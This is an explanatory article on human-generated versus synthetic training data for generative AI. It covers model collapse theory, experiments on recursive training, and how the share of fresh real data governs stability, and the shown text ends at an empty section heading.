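# Human-generated data and independent human perspectives as a source of novelty for AI

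## What human input to AI consists of, and what counts as novelty

Generative AI systems learn from examples and then produce new material of the same general kind, such as text, images or computer code. Most of the examples came from people, who wrote the books and web pages, took the photographs and later graded the systems' answers. That dependence has weakened, because developers now train models partly on text that other models wrote and use software to grade many of the answers that people used to grade. Researchers disagree about whether future systems will still need people as a source of new material, variety and correction, or whether the existing human record and enough computation will be sufficient.

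### How a generative model learns

A language model, the kind of generative model behind ChatGPT, handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "she poured herself a cup of", a model might give "tea" 50 percent and "coffee" 40 percent, and spread the last 10 percent over thousands of other tokens, including "broth", "sake" and "petrol". An assignment of probabilities to all possible outcomes is called a distribution. To write, the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats the process.

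The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. *RLP* (2025), a paper on training methods, calls this next-token prediction the standard objective. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 50 percent and about 6.9 for 0.1 percent. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to lower the penalty. Averaged over a lot of text, the penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. A pre-trained model is therefore an estimate of how people write, based on whatever sample of writing its developers collected.

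"Broth", "sake" and the other rare continuations form the tail of the distribution. Each is improbable, but together such cases often make up a large share of the whole. Topics have tails too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, cites a study in which AI models correctly answered 79 percent of questions about everyday US culture and 12 percent of questions about Ethiopian culture. More than 100 million people live in Ethiopia, but daily life there is rare in the training text, most of which comes from Western sources. What is in the tail therefore depends on who wrote the text and who collected it.

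After pre-training, developers adapt the model to particular uses, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reproduced the whole sequence on a small scale with chess. The researchers collected 54 billion tokens of fast games that people had played on the website Lichess in 2022 and pre-trained models on varying amounts of this data. After fine-tuning the models on examples, they used reinforcement learning on 156,000 chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 if all its moves matched the solution and 0 otherwise. The game records, by contrast, had taught the models how people tend to play, including their blunders.

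The stored solution in the chess experiment is an example of a verifier, which is anything that accepts or rejects a model's output. A test suite is another example. If a model writes a program to sort numbers, the tests feed it 3, 1, 2 and accept it only if it returns 1, 2, 3. Proof checkers, laboratory experiments, people and other models can also be verifiers. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why the developers of the Mellum 2 language models chose programmatic checks over human ratings. Learning from human ratings usually means training an extra model to predict what the raters would prefer, and its errors can overwhelm the signal. Every task in the Mellum 2 training set had an unambiguous check, so the developers did without the extra model. Someone still had to choose the tasks and decide what would count as correct.

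Synthetic data are training data that a model produced, either from scratch or by rewriting existing material. Human data are text, images, judgments or behaviour that people produced without a generative model doing it for them. For example, an old encyclopedia article is human data, but a model's paraphrase of it is synthetic. An essay that a student drafted with a chatbot and then half rewrote falls between the two, and a growing part of the web is probably like that. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual loop for producing synthetic data. A generator turns a small set of seed examples into a large amount of raw data, which developers then filter and score.

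The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six openly released language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team pre-trained four of them on a shared corpus of 22 trillion tokens, and its pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pre-training, much of it reworked from existing documents or built around mathematics and code. A recent model may therefore train on synthetic text on the same scale as text written directly by people. The share of synthetic text doesn't measure how much of the model's knowledge originated with machines, because a paraphrase carries over facts that a person first recorded.

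### Four kinds of human input

"Human input" includes several things that people supply in different ways, and an AI system might learn to do without one while still depending on another.

The archive is the stock of human records that already exists: libraries, the web as it stood last year, the chess games played on Lichess in 2022. It is much larger than the material that developers add later. For Olmo 3, an open language model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens in the main stage of pre-training and 45 billion in post-training, less than a hundredth as many. If everyone stopped writing tomorrow, developers could still train models on the archive for as long as they kept the files.

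People also keep producing new records, which make up the flow. It includes whatever has happened or changed since the archive closed, such as election results, prices and new slang. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, developers keep deployed models current by further fine-tuning and by connecting them to external databases of recent facts, so they don't have to repeat all of pre-training. Anything in the flow joins the archive as soon as somebody stores it, so the two differ only in time, but a model trained on the entire archive can still be a year out of date.

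Judgments are ratings, corrections and choices of task. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and their preferences supply the score. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes an industry of brokers, such as Mercor and Surge, that recruit programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists to write difficult prompts, assess a model's reasoning and grade its output. A grader who marks one of two answers as better supplies only one bit of data, but that choice may draw on twenty years of legal practice.

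An independent perspective is a view from someone who does not share the model's habits and blind spots, and so may disagree with it where it is wrong. Unlike an ordinary judgment, it is valuable because of this difference from the model. A grader who always agreed with the model could be accurate and still add nothing the model lacked. A second copy of the model is a poor source of independence because it tends to go wrong on the same questions.

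In 2026, an AI gave mathematicians an approach they had overlooked. An amateur used ChatGPT to solve a conjecture by Paul Erdős, the twentieth-century Hungarian mathematician, that had resisted human effort for 60 years. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao explained that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard sequence of moves. The model began with a formula that was well known in neighbouring areas but that nobody had thought to apply to this problem. According to the same article, the raw proof was quite poor, and an expert had to sift through it to understand the idea. This is a single success, and news reports seldom cover unusual approaches that fail, so it is weak evidence of how often a fresh starting point helps. The dispute about human input is largely about whether people can give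 very capable AI systems a similarly independent perspective.

### Three senses of novelty

Most claims about whether machines can produce something new depend on who it must be new to. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished two kinds of creativity in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010). An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, even if it has been in textbooks for years. It is historically creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Novelty alone is easy to achieve, since a random string of letters is almost certainly new to everyone, so Boden also required that a creative idea be surprising and valuable.

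Boden's personal sense of novelty can apply to language models. A text is new to a model to the extent that the model could not have predicted it. Yesterday's football scores are new to a model whose training data ended last month, even though anyone who watched the matches already knows them. A folk remedy that a whole village knows but nobody has written down is also new to the model. This is the kind of novelty that matters for training, because a model learns little from text it already predicts well.

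Results that are new to everyone are much rarer, and outsiders easily mistake the weaker kind of novelty for them. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported that by early 2026 AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column of the website that tracks them. Most of that help was literature search. For instance, Google's Gemini found an offhand remark in a 1981 paper that settled one of the problems, though its author hadn't noticed. The solution was new to the people who kept the list, but it had already been published. In at least two cases, a model built an original proof with little human help. Stronger results followed within months. Physics World reported OpenAI's announcement that it had used AI to disprove Erdős's planar unit distance conjecture, a result that was new to everyone. The conjecture concerns how many pairs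 among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

Even so, it was a new consequence of what people already knew. It followed from the definitions of point, plane and distance, but someone still had to find the argument. Boden describes the surprise we feel when an idea turns out to fit a way of thinking we already had, though we had not realised it was part of it. Such consequences can be close to inexhaustible. People have long since made every possible move in noughts-and-crosses, but the possible moves in chess, though finite, are astronomically many. Strong players still discover things that nobody had seen in the game, even though its rules fit on a page.

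New information about the world is different because it concerns contingent facts, which describe how the world happens to be and cannot be deduced. For example, a reader of old newspapers could estimate the odds of a later election, perhaps very well, but finding out who won requires counting the votes. Telescopes and automated laboratories also bring in contingent facts, so a need for new information is not automatically a need for people. The exception is information that originates with people, even if machines record it, such as what they want, how they now use a word, or how a treatment feels to the patient.

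The distinction between new information and a consequence of what one already knows is clear in principle but less so in practice. A mathematician cannot derive everything that follows from the axioms in one lifetime, so a colleague's theorem is much like new information to them. A machine with vastly more computation could work out for itself more of what people could tell it.

### Three strengths of the question

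A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the idea. Such a system would by assumption be better than any person at writing books, grading answers and choosing experiments, so whatever people could still offer it would have to come from something other than superior ability.

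The question of whether AI needs human input can mean three things. The strongest version is whether a system would stall or decay if people contributed nothing further. Model collapse, the degradation of successive models trained on earlier models' output, is the best-known reason to think that systems built with today's methods might. A weaker version is whether a system does better with human input than without it. One useful correction in a year would be enough for a yes. The practical version is whether human input is worth the money and time, which could instead go to more computation, another model's review or a better instrument.

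Evidence for one claim about the value of human input does not establish a stronger claim. If a program reaches a superhuman level at a board game without human examples, then human examples were unnecessary for that game. People might still have added something, and they might still be necessary in fields without fixed rules. People just as often make the opposite error, concluding that models will always need experts because an expert caught a model's mistake. A less expensive check might also have caught it.

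Whether human judgment is worth its cost also depends on the work. The Mellum 2 developers used automatic checks instead of human ratings for every task in their reinforcement learning. The eleven mathematicians behind First Proof, a February 2026 challenge that set AI systems ten problems from the mathematicians' own unpublished research, had no such checks and had to read every submission themselves. One of them, Lauren Williams of Harvard, told Scientific American that a model will offer a solution 90 percent of the time and sound confident about it. Where no automatic check exists, developers are currently willing to pay for expertise. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) put the broker's value in November 2026 at about twice what it had been a year earlier. That is fair evidence that buyers think expert judgment is worth its price for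 2026 models, but much weaker evidence about later ones, partly because Mercor's experts are paid to train the systems that may eventually take over their grading.

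## Why models trained on their own output lose rare cases

Suppose a developer uses a pre-trained model to produce a new body of text as large as the human text it learned from, discards the human text, and trains a second model on the new text. The second model estimates how the first model writes, which is itself an estimate of how people write. The developer can repeat this with a third model and a fourth, and researchers call each round a generation.

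In this regime, known as replacement, synthetic data take the place of older data, whereas under accumulation developers add synthetic data to the data they already have. Replacement is harsher and easier to analyse, so most early work on model collapse assumed it.

### What sampling alone removes

Some rare cases are lost even if every model learns perfectly. A case can be a word, a fact or a whole sentence. Suppose a model is only a table of frequencies, so that a case making up 3 percent of the data also makes up 3 percent of the model's output on average. If a case has probability q, one draw from the model misses it with probability 1 − q, and a sample of M draws misses it with probability (1 − q)^M. When q = 1/M, so the case turns up once on average, this is about 37 percent for any large M. The sample misses a case ten times as rare about 90 percent of the time and almost never misses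 one ten times as common.

A missing case never comes back, because the next table gives it a frequency of zero. If M is 1,000 and half of the original distribution consists of 500 rare cases, each with a probability of 0.1 percent, the first generation loses about 184 of them on average. The other 316 still make up about half of the output, because chance raises the shares of some cases as much as it lowers the shares of others. Somebody who measured only the total share of rare cases in the output would not notice the loss.

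Overall variety declines far more slowly. One way to measure it is the chance, D, that two random draws from the model differ. Two draws from the next table are two random picks from the M samples. With probability 1/M, both picks land on the same sample, so the draws are identical. Otherwise they are two separate samples from the old table, which differ with probability D. The expected new value is therefore (1 − 1/M) × D. D halves in about 690 generations when M = 1,000, and in about 690,000 when M = 1 million. Population geneticists use the same calculation for the random loss of gene variants in small populations.

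In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, the best-known paper on the subject, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed that a model of this kind always ends with a single case filling the whole distribution. Each case's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability, so even a case that starts with a 30 percent share has a 70 percent chance of eventually disappearing.

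### The same loop with a bell curve

Something similar happens to quantities that vary continuously, such as height. Suppose the model is a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, defined by its mean and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). In each generation, we draw n heights from the current curve and compute a new mean and variance from them.

The mean of n draws differs from the mean of the curve by a random amount, and the expected square of that difference is the curve's variance divided by n. The differences in successive generations are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up. After t generations, the expected squared distance between the curve's mean and the original mean is t/n times the original variance. With 100 heights per generation, it equals the original variance after 100 generations.

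Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages exactly 1, so the expected variance never changes. But a product of such factors tends towards zero. For example, if the factor is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance, one rise and one fall leave 0.75 of the starting variance. With 100 heights per generation, a typical run loses about 1 percent of its variance per generation, while a few runs with enormous variance keep the average at its original level.

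Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance goes to zero with probability 1. They also proved that the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Their measure, the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, combines the gap between the means with the difference in spread. Both results can be true because different runs produce them. In a typical run, the mean moves less and less as the variance shrinks, and it settles near its starting point but not at it. In the rare runs where the variance grows very large, the mean moves so far that these runs dominate the average distance.

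### Why the loop behaves like a fair game

In both examples, the average over all possible runs stays the same while nearly every run loses its variety. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) gave a general reason for this in *Lost in Retraining*. They studied exponential families, a large class of statistical models, fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the data as probable as possible. For these models, this method sets the model's expected statistics equal to the averages in the data. For example, a coin model fitted to 60 heads in 100 tosses gets a 60 percent chance of heads, so the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses is again 60.

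A sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value is a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the statistic can only move within fixed bounds, like the number of heads, it cannot fluctuate forever and must end in an absorbing state, a value that the process cannot leave. The coin has two absorbing states, 0 heads and 100 heads. Once a sample contains 100 heads, for example, the fitted coin always lands heads, and every later sample is the same. Because the expected number of heads stays at 60, the process ends at 100 heads with probability 60 percent and at 0 heads with probability 40 percent.

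How much variety survives depends on the model. When Jangjoo and colleagues added an interaction between the tiny magnets in their model, which point up or down, the process could also stop where every sample had the same number pointing up, in any arrangement. This preserved part of the original variety. In some of their models, one outside data point per generation was enough to prevent collapse. They warn, however, that large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes and operate in a very different regime.

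### What happens in neural networks

A neural network gives some probability to sentences that were not in its training data, so a case missing from one sample is not necessarily lost for good. But a network also makes errors that a frequency table does not. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three sources of error. Statistical approximation error, which they consider the primary one, comes from finite sampling and vanishes as the sample size goes to infinity. Functional expressivity error arises when the model cannot represent the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to the heights of toddlers and adults peaks at a height that few of them have, however large the sample. Without the other two errors, this would happen only in the first generation, because a bell curve can represent the output of another bell curve exactly. Functional approximation error comes from the training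 procedure, which may settle on a poor fit when a better one exists.

To see how these errors combine, the team ran the loop on OPT-125M, a small Meta language model with 125 million parameters. They measured its perplexity on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity expresses the average prediction penalty as a number of choices, so a perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. The researchers then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and fine-tuned the next model on these continuations.

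When the team kept none of the original data, perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points over the generations. This was a serious loss, although the models still predicted Wikipedia much better than OPT-125M had before any fine-tuning. When every generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, the loss was minor. Given a passage on English church towers, the first model continued with a muddled paragraph about revival architecture. The fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The team suspected that repetition might be the cause and penalised repeated phrases, but this doubled the perplexity compared with the original.

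The experiment did not isolate the loss caused by sampling, because it generated text with five-way beam search. Beam search keeps the five most probable continuations at each step and outputs the best one, so it leaves out unlikely continuations that random draws would sometimes include. Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also more text that the original would almost never have written. The loop therefore removed some rare cases and added errors that an observer could mistake for variety.

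Image models degrade in a similar way. Alemohammad and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, named the condition Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with an animal that eats its own kind. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, say the work examines the trade-off between precision and recall and the role of fresh real data. Precision is the share of generated images that look real, and recall is the share of real variety that the generated images cover. A model that draws the same convincing face again and again can have high precision but poor recall. In one experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on images of faces. According to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critical review of model collapse research, the model's Fréchet Inception Distance doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. This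 score is the Wasserstein-2 distance between Gaussians fitted to the features of the real and generated images, so a higher value is worse.

Larger language models have also declined steeply when trained on their own output. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) put four code-writing models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters through five rounds of this training. In each round, the researchers fine-tuned the next model on 5,000 programs written by the current one. They tested the models on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. Without any filter, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B fell from solving 37 percent of the problems to 4 percent, and Code Llama-7B fell from 29 to 13 percent. In other runs, the researchers discarded programs that failed to compile, or had the model rate its own code and kept the top quarter. These filters often softened the fall, but every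 variant finished below its starting score. The filters were weak checks on correctness, since a program can compile and still give wrong answers.

Such declines are much too fast for sampling loss alone to explain. If each program counts as one draw from a frequency table, the chance that two draws differ should fall by only about 0.1 percent over five rounds of 5,000 samples. Sampling loss explains why the rarest cases disappear first, but most of the damage in a short experiment must have another cause, such as poor fitting, the decoding method or a flaw in the procedure.

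Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found a flaw of this kind in their own loops. Sampling software draws random numbers from a generator that starts from a number called a seed. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, setting a single seed for a whole batch gives every request the same random draws at each step, which favors the same words in hundreds of unrelated texts at once. Reusing that seed in the next generation favors those words again, and more strongly, because the model has just trained on them. Liu and Han used StableLM-2-1.6B to continue prompts from Wikipedia and measured the fraction of four-word sequences that were distinct. This fraction fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations when every generation used the same shared seed. It ended at 0.95 with a new shared seed for each generation and stayed above 0.99 with a separate seed for each request.

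The researchers tested eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the shared, repeated seed caused the fast loss of variety in seven of them. Without it, five of the eight drifted slowly, as the theory predicts. The other three became incoherent while their variety scores stayed high, so counting distinct phrases missed the damage. A rapid collapse in a published experiment can therefore come from the sampling software, although this does not explain the OPT-125M result, since beam search makes no random draws. Liu and Han identified one peer-reviewed study, with a model of 27 billion parameters, whose released data contain the kind of repeated text that a shared seed would produce.

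The way a model is retrained also affects how much diversity it loses. Gu and colleagues ran 50 generations in two ways, using the same rule for mixing real and synthetic text. In one version each generation restarted from the same base model, and in the other it continued from the previous generation's weights. They measured how much of the space of possible meanings the outputs filled, using the logarithm of a determinant computed from numerical representations of the texts. The measure fell by about 150 when the model restarted and by about 1,540 when the weights carried over. Gu and colleagues regard the second version as the realistic one. Schaeffer and colleagues disagree because, as far as they know, no developer has built a frontier model by continuing from its predecessor's parameters in this way.

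### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 publications on model collapse and found eight definitions in use, some of them incompatible. Under three of them, a model has collapsed if its average error on real data (population risk) rises catastrophically, rises at all, or keeps rising without limit. Four others concern the shape of the model's output: the variance shrinks towards zero, whole groups of cases vanish or blur together, the tail of rare cases disappears, or the model generates things that real data would never contain. Under the last, collapse means that synthetic data worsen the scaling law, the rule for how much a model improves with more data.

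Their first case comes from the 2023 preprint of the paper by Shumailov and colleagues. The preprint defined early collapse as losing the tail and late collapse as confusing different groups of cases. But its Gaussian theorem was about an expected distance that grows without limit because the mean wanders. The tails do disappear as the variance shrinks, but their loss does not cause the distance to grow.

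The same problem arises in the preprint's language experiment, where perplexity on real text rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above that of the first model. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this is collapse if the word means invented material, since later generations produced text that the original model would never have written, but not if it means unlimited error, lost groups or a lost tail. They are right about unlimited error, but an average is poor evidence about the tail, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. If a model halves the probability of something that makes up 0.1 percent of all text, its perplexity rises by less than a tenth of a percent. A model could therefore lose many rare cases while its average score levelled off.

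The other case is the StyleGAN2 experiment, in which synthetic images accumulated with the earlier data. The distance score doubled, and Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same plotted results and concluded that the model had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped growing. They took the result as support for accumulation. Both readings fit the data. The doubling matters to a user who needs good quality now, while the plateau matters more to someone asking whether the loop can continue indefinitely.

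### How realistic the loop is

The alarming results mostly come from replacing earlier training data with model output, which Schaeffer and colleagues consider unrealistic. They say developers use more computation and more data with each model, filter the data better, and keep human text alongside the synthetic text, although the human share is falling. Under these conditions, they expect that the average error will not rise catastrophically or grow without limit.

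Schaeffer and colleagues also object that many papers ignore how long collapse takes. In the frequency-table model, the number of generations before a single case remains grows in proportion to the number of samples. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. This is a fair answer to the claim that total collapse is near, but rare cases can still disappear early. In the same model, a case expected to appear once in the sample has a 37 percent chance of vanishing in the first generation, whether the sample holds a thousand tokens or a quadrillion. In a larger sample, the cases at this risk are just rarer. Schaeffer and colleagues do expect future models to lose some of the rare cases in real data, but they say that nobody knows how much or how quickly, and they note that the harm often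 falls on minority groups.

Evidence of collapse in a deployed system is lacking. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) calls collapse a practical risk wherever developers repeatedly reuse synthetic data, but its examples come from research settings. The K2-Horizon models trained on trillions of synthetic tokens and did not collapse in any obvious sense, but training on reworked documents is a less severe test than training on a model's own unconstrained output.

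The lack of reported cases is reassuring about the dramatic kind of collapse, in which a model repeats itself or lists jackrabbits, because customers would notice. It is little evidence that models are keeping rare cases, because developers seldom publish the full composition of their training data or the results of failed runs, and outsiders mostly compare models by average scores. If a new model answered 8 percent of questions about Ethiopian culture correctly and an older one had answered 12 percent, almost no general benchmark would show the difference. To detect the loss, researchers would have to put the same rare questions to successive models, and even then they would have to separate the effect of synthetic data from every other change in training.

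## How much real data keeps repeated training stable

Keeping the old data alongside the synthetic data gives a very different result from discarding it. Linear regression, a model simple enough to solve exactly, shows why. It predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs, such as a house price from floor area, age and distance to the centre. Suppose a statistician estimates the weights from a set of real sales. She then generates an equally large set of artificial sales from the fitted model, adding as much random noise as real prices have, and fits a second model to them. The test error is the average squared gap between a model's predictions and those of the true weights.

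### Three regimes in a linear model

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares how this error grows under three regimes. With d inputs, T sales per generation and noise of variance σ², the first model's error is σ²d/(T − d − 1), and each later model's error is a multiple of that.

Under replacement, each model starts from its predecessor's weights and adds a new random error of the same average size, so after n generations the average squared error is n times the first generation's. If the statistician still discards the old data but makes i times as many artificial sales for generation i, the squared error added by that generation shrinks to 1/i. The total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, then grows like the logarithm of n, slowly but without limit. Under accumulation, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of all the data, so it moves the weights by only 1/i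 of its own noise. Generation i therefore adds squared error in proportion to 1/i², and the total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first generation's error.

The table gives the test error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Generations | Replacement | Replacement with ever larger synthetic sets | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
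| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

The middle column is a borderline case. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, showed that the error in a purely synthetic loop stays bounded if the training set grows faster than linearly with the number of generations. When they estimated an average and doubled the sample each generation, the final squared error was only twice that of the first model. This requires a lot of computation, since the twentieth synthetic set would be about a million times the size of the original. If the fitting method also has a systematic bias, the sets must grow even faster.

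Even when the error stays bounded, it is larger than the first model's. In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) obtained the same factor of π²/6 for estimating an average, and pointed out that ignoring all data after the first round would do better, with a factor of 1. In these simple models, adding a model's own output to a fixed set of real data keeps the error bounded but adds no information.

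### Stories, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues then ran the loop on neural networks. They pre-trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of 470 million tokens of stories at a kindergarten reading level. In each generation they sampled a new collection of the same size from the latest model, then trained a fresh model either on the new stories alone or on the original collection plus all the stories generated so far.

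The smallest model began with an average prediction penalty of 1.82 on held-out stories. Under replacement, the penalty rose to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth, so perplexity rose from about 6 to 18. Under accumulation, the penalty fell slightly, to 1.74 in the fourth generation. Purely synthetic sets of growing size gave 2.18, between the other two, as the linear model predicts. The largest model followed the same pattern. Replacement raised the penalty far more when the researchers sampled at a low temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely words even more often. The smallest model's penalty then reached 9.85 by the tenth generation.

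The improvement under accumulation probably comes from extra training, not from the synthetic data itself. Later models trained on more text and so took more training steps, and the early ones had not finished learning. When the researchers used only a fifth of the stories, training the first model for three passes instead of one cut its penalty from 2.56 to 1.99.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment were synthetic. The result shows that repeated training can keep a model close to a fixed body of text, whether people or models wrote that text. It is weak evidence that repeated training would preserve the rare material in human writing, because stories in simple language for small children contain little such material.

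The other two experiments did start from data that no language model had written. One trained GeoDiff, a model that proposes three-dimensional shapes for molecules, on 40,000 shapes of drug-like molecules. Over eight generations, accumulation kept the test loss roughly constant, while replacement raised it sharply in the first synthetic generation and only a little afterward.

The third used CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs of faces, and variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and rebuild it from the code. Under replacement, every model ended up generating essentially one face. With accumulation, test error kept rising, but much more slowly. The generated faces continued to vary along major lines such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. Yet when given a real photograph of someone in glasses, the same model rebuilt the glasses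 accurately. It could still represent glasses but almost never generated them on its own, which would look like the loss of a tail to someone who saw only the output.

Accumulation may also work less well when each round adds a great deal of synthetic data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention an earlier image experiment by Martínez and others in which quality fell fast even though the data accumulated. In that experiment, collapse seemed to occur only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as the existing collection.

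### One real data point per generation

None of these loops received any real data after the first generation. Jangjoo and colleagues, who proved that a closed loop loses its variety, also studied a loop under replacement that receives a little real data. Each training set contains M samples from the previous model and m fresh samples from the true distribution, q.

For large M, such a loop need not settle on a single model. It keeps moving among models, and in the long run it spends a fixed share of its time near each possible one. These shares are its stationary distribution. For models fitted by maximum likelihood, Jangjoo and colleagues found that this distribution is proportional to exp(−2m × KL(q, model)). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra average prediction penalty for using the model instead of q, and it is zero only when the two match. The loop therefore spends most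 of its time near models close to q, which is why a single outside point per generation (m = 1) could prevent collapse in some of their models.

The formula does not include M, so one real point among a million synthetic ones has the same long-run effect as one among a thousand. In each generation, the real points move the parameters towards the truth by an amount proportional to m/M, while sampling noise adds variance proportional to 1/M. Over M generations, both effects add up to amounts that don't depend on M.

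The formula guarantees much less accuracy than it may seem to. For example, suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and each generation trains on one real toss among many thousands of synthetic ones. The model's probability of heads averages 60 percent over time, but its standard deviation is 28 percentage points. In about a tenth of generations, the model gives heads a probability above 95 percent. It always recovers eventually because the real tosses keep coming, but it is too unreliable to use in the meantime. With 100 real tosses per generation, the standard deviation falls to about 3.5 points.

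A similar calculation works for any model of this class with d parameters, if m is large relative to d. Near the truth, the KL divergence is approximately quadratic in the parameter errors, so the stationary distribution is approximately a bell curve and the expected KL error is about d/(4m). An ordinary fit to n real points has an expected error of about d/(2n), so the loop is about as accurate as a single fit to 2m real points, however long it runs. After 1,000 generations with 100 real tosses each, the loop has used 100,000 real tosses, but the model is only about as good as one fitted to 200, because replacement discards the rest of the information.

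One point per generation prevents degeneracy in these models but not inaccuracy, and neither result carries over automatically to large neural networks.

Jangjoo and colleagues also found that regularisation, a penalty that keeps parameters near preset values, can stop the collapse without outside data. The preset values then determine where the parameters drift, so the model's output stays varied but does not stay accurate. In one of their examples, a model of random counts, regularisation did not stop the collapse, but adding a single real data point per generation did.

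### How the share of real data sets the pace

The developer can do much better by adding fresh real data and keeping all data from earlier rounds. Suppose a share r of each round's new batch is real, the current model generates the rest, and the examples aren't labeled as real or generated.

Amin and colleagues solved this case exactly for estimating an average. In round t, the new batch is 1/t of all the data, and only its real part corrects the current estimate. If a fraction r of each batch is real, each round multiplies the error left over from earlier rounds by 1 − r/t, which over many rounds shrinks it roughly like t^(−r). Sampling noise in each batch adds new error, which shrinks like 1/√t, the ordinary rate for clean data. The error that shrinks more slowly sets the overall rate. If more than half of each batch is real, the estimate therefore improves at the ordinary rate, though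 with a larger constant, but with less than half it improves only like t^(−r).

The error therefore shrinks much more slowly when the share of real data is small. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds with clean data, 16 times as many with a 25 percent share of real data, and about 1,000 times as many with a 10 percent share. With no fresh real data, the exponent is zero, so the old error never shrinks.

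*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) extended the result beyond averages. If a learning method's error shrinks like t^(−p) when it is trained on clean data, then in the contaminated loop it shrinks at least as fast as t^(−min(p, r)), apart from a logarithmic factor when p and r are equal. The supply of real data therefore sets the speed of learning when r is below p, and the method itself sets it when r is above p. In simulations of 2,000 rounds with three kinds of model, the observed rates broadly agreed with the formula.

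They also fine-tuned a pre-trained language model of 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds of about a million tokens each. With no real text, the variety of words and short phrases in the output fell nearly to zero, and perplexity on unseen articles got steadily worse. With 10 percent real text, variety held up and perplexity kept improving. Image models trained on handwritten digits also improved steadily only when some of the images in each round were real.

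These experiments are encouraging, but they don't quite test the theorem, which assumes that the learner retrains on all the data. In the experiments, each round started from the previous round's weights and trained only on its own batch, so earlier data affected the model only through those weights. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their assumptions do not directly cover the prediction loss that language models minimise. As before, average perplexity could keep falling while rare cases disappeared.

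Repeated training converges on whatever the fresh data represent. Wang and colleagues show that if every batch of real text comes from the same skewed sample of people, the model converges to that sample as fast as it would converge to the truth with representative data. If collectors correct the skew over time, the model can still reach the truth, but no faster than they correct it. These speeds also assume a continuing supply of fresh human text. How much of it exists and how clean it is are separate questions.

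Synthetic data disrupts some learning tasks more than it disrupts estimating an average. Amin and colleagues considered a classifier that must learn a cutoff on a line, such as the passing mark in an exam, from examples labelled pass or fail. They proved that repeatedly choosing the best-fitting cutoff can stall once more than half of the labels are synthetic. For example, if the first model sets the cutoff too low, most later labels between its cutoff and the true one will be wrong, so the best-fitting cutoff repeats the mistake. Other algorithms they constructed reach the right answer at any level of contamination, if computation is unlimited. They also showed that, even for averages, giving extra weight to the early, cleaner rounds beats treating all data alike when contamination is high enough.

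### When accumulation fails

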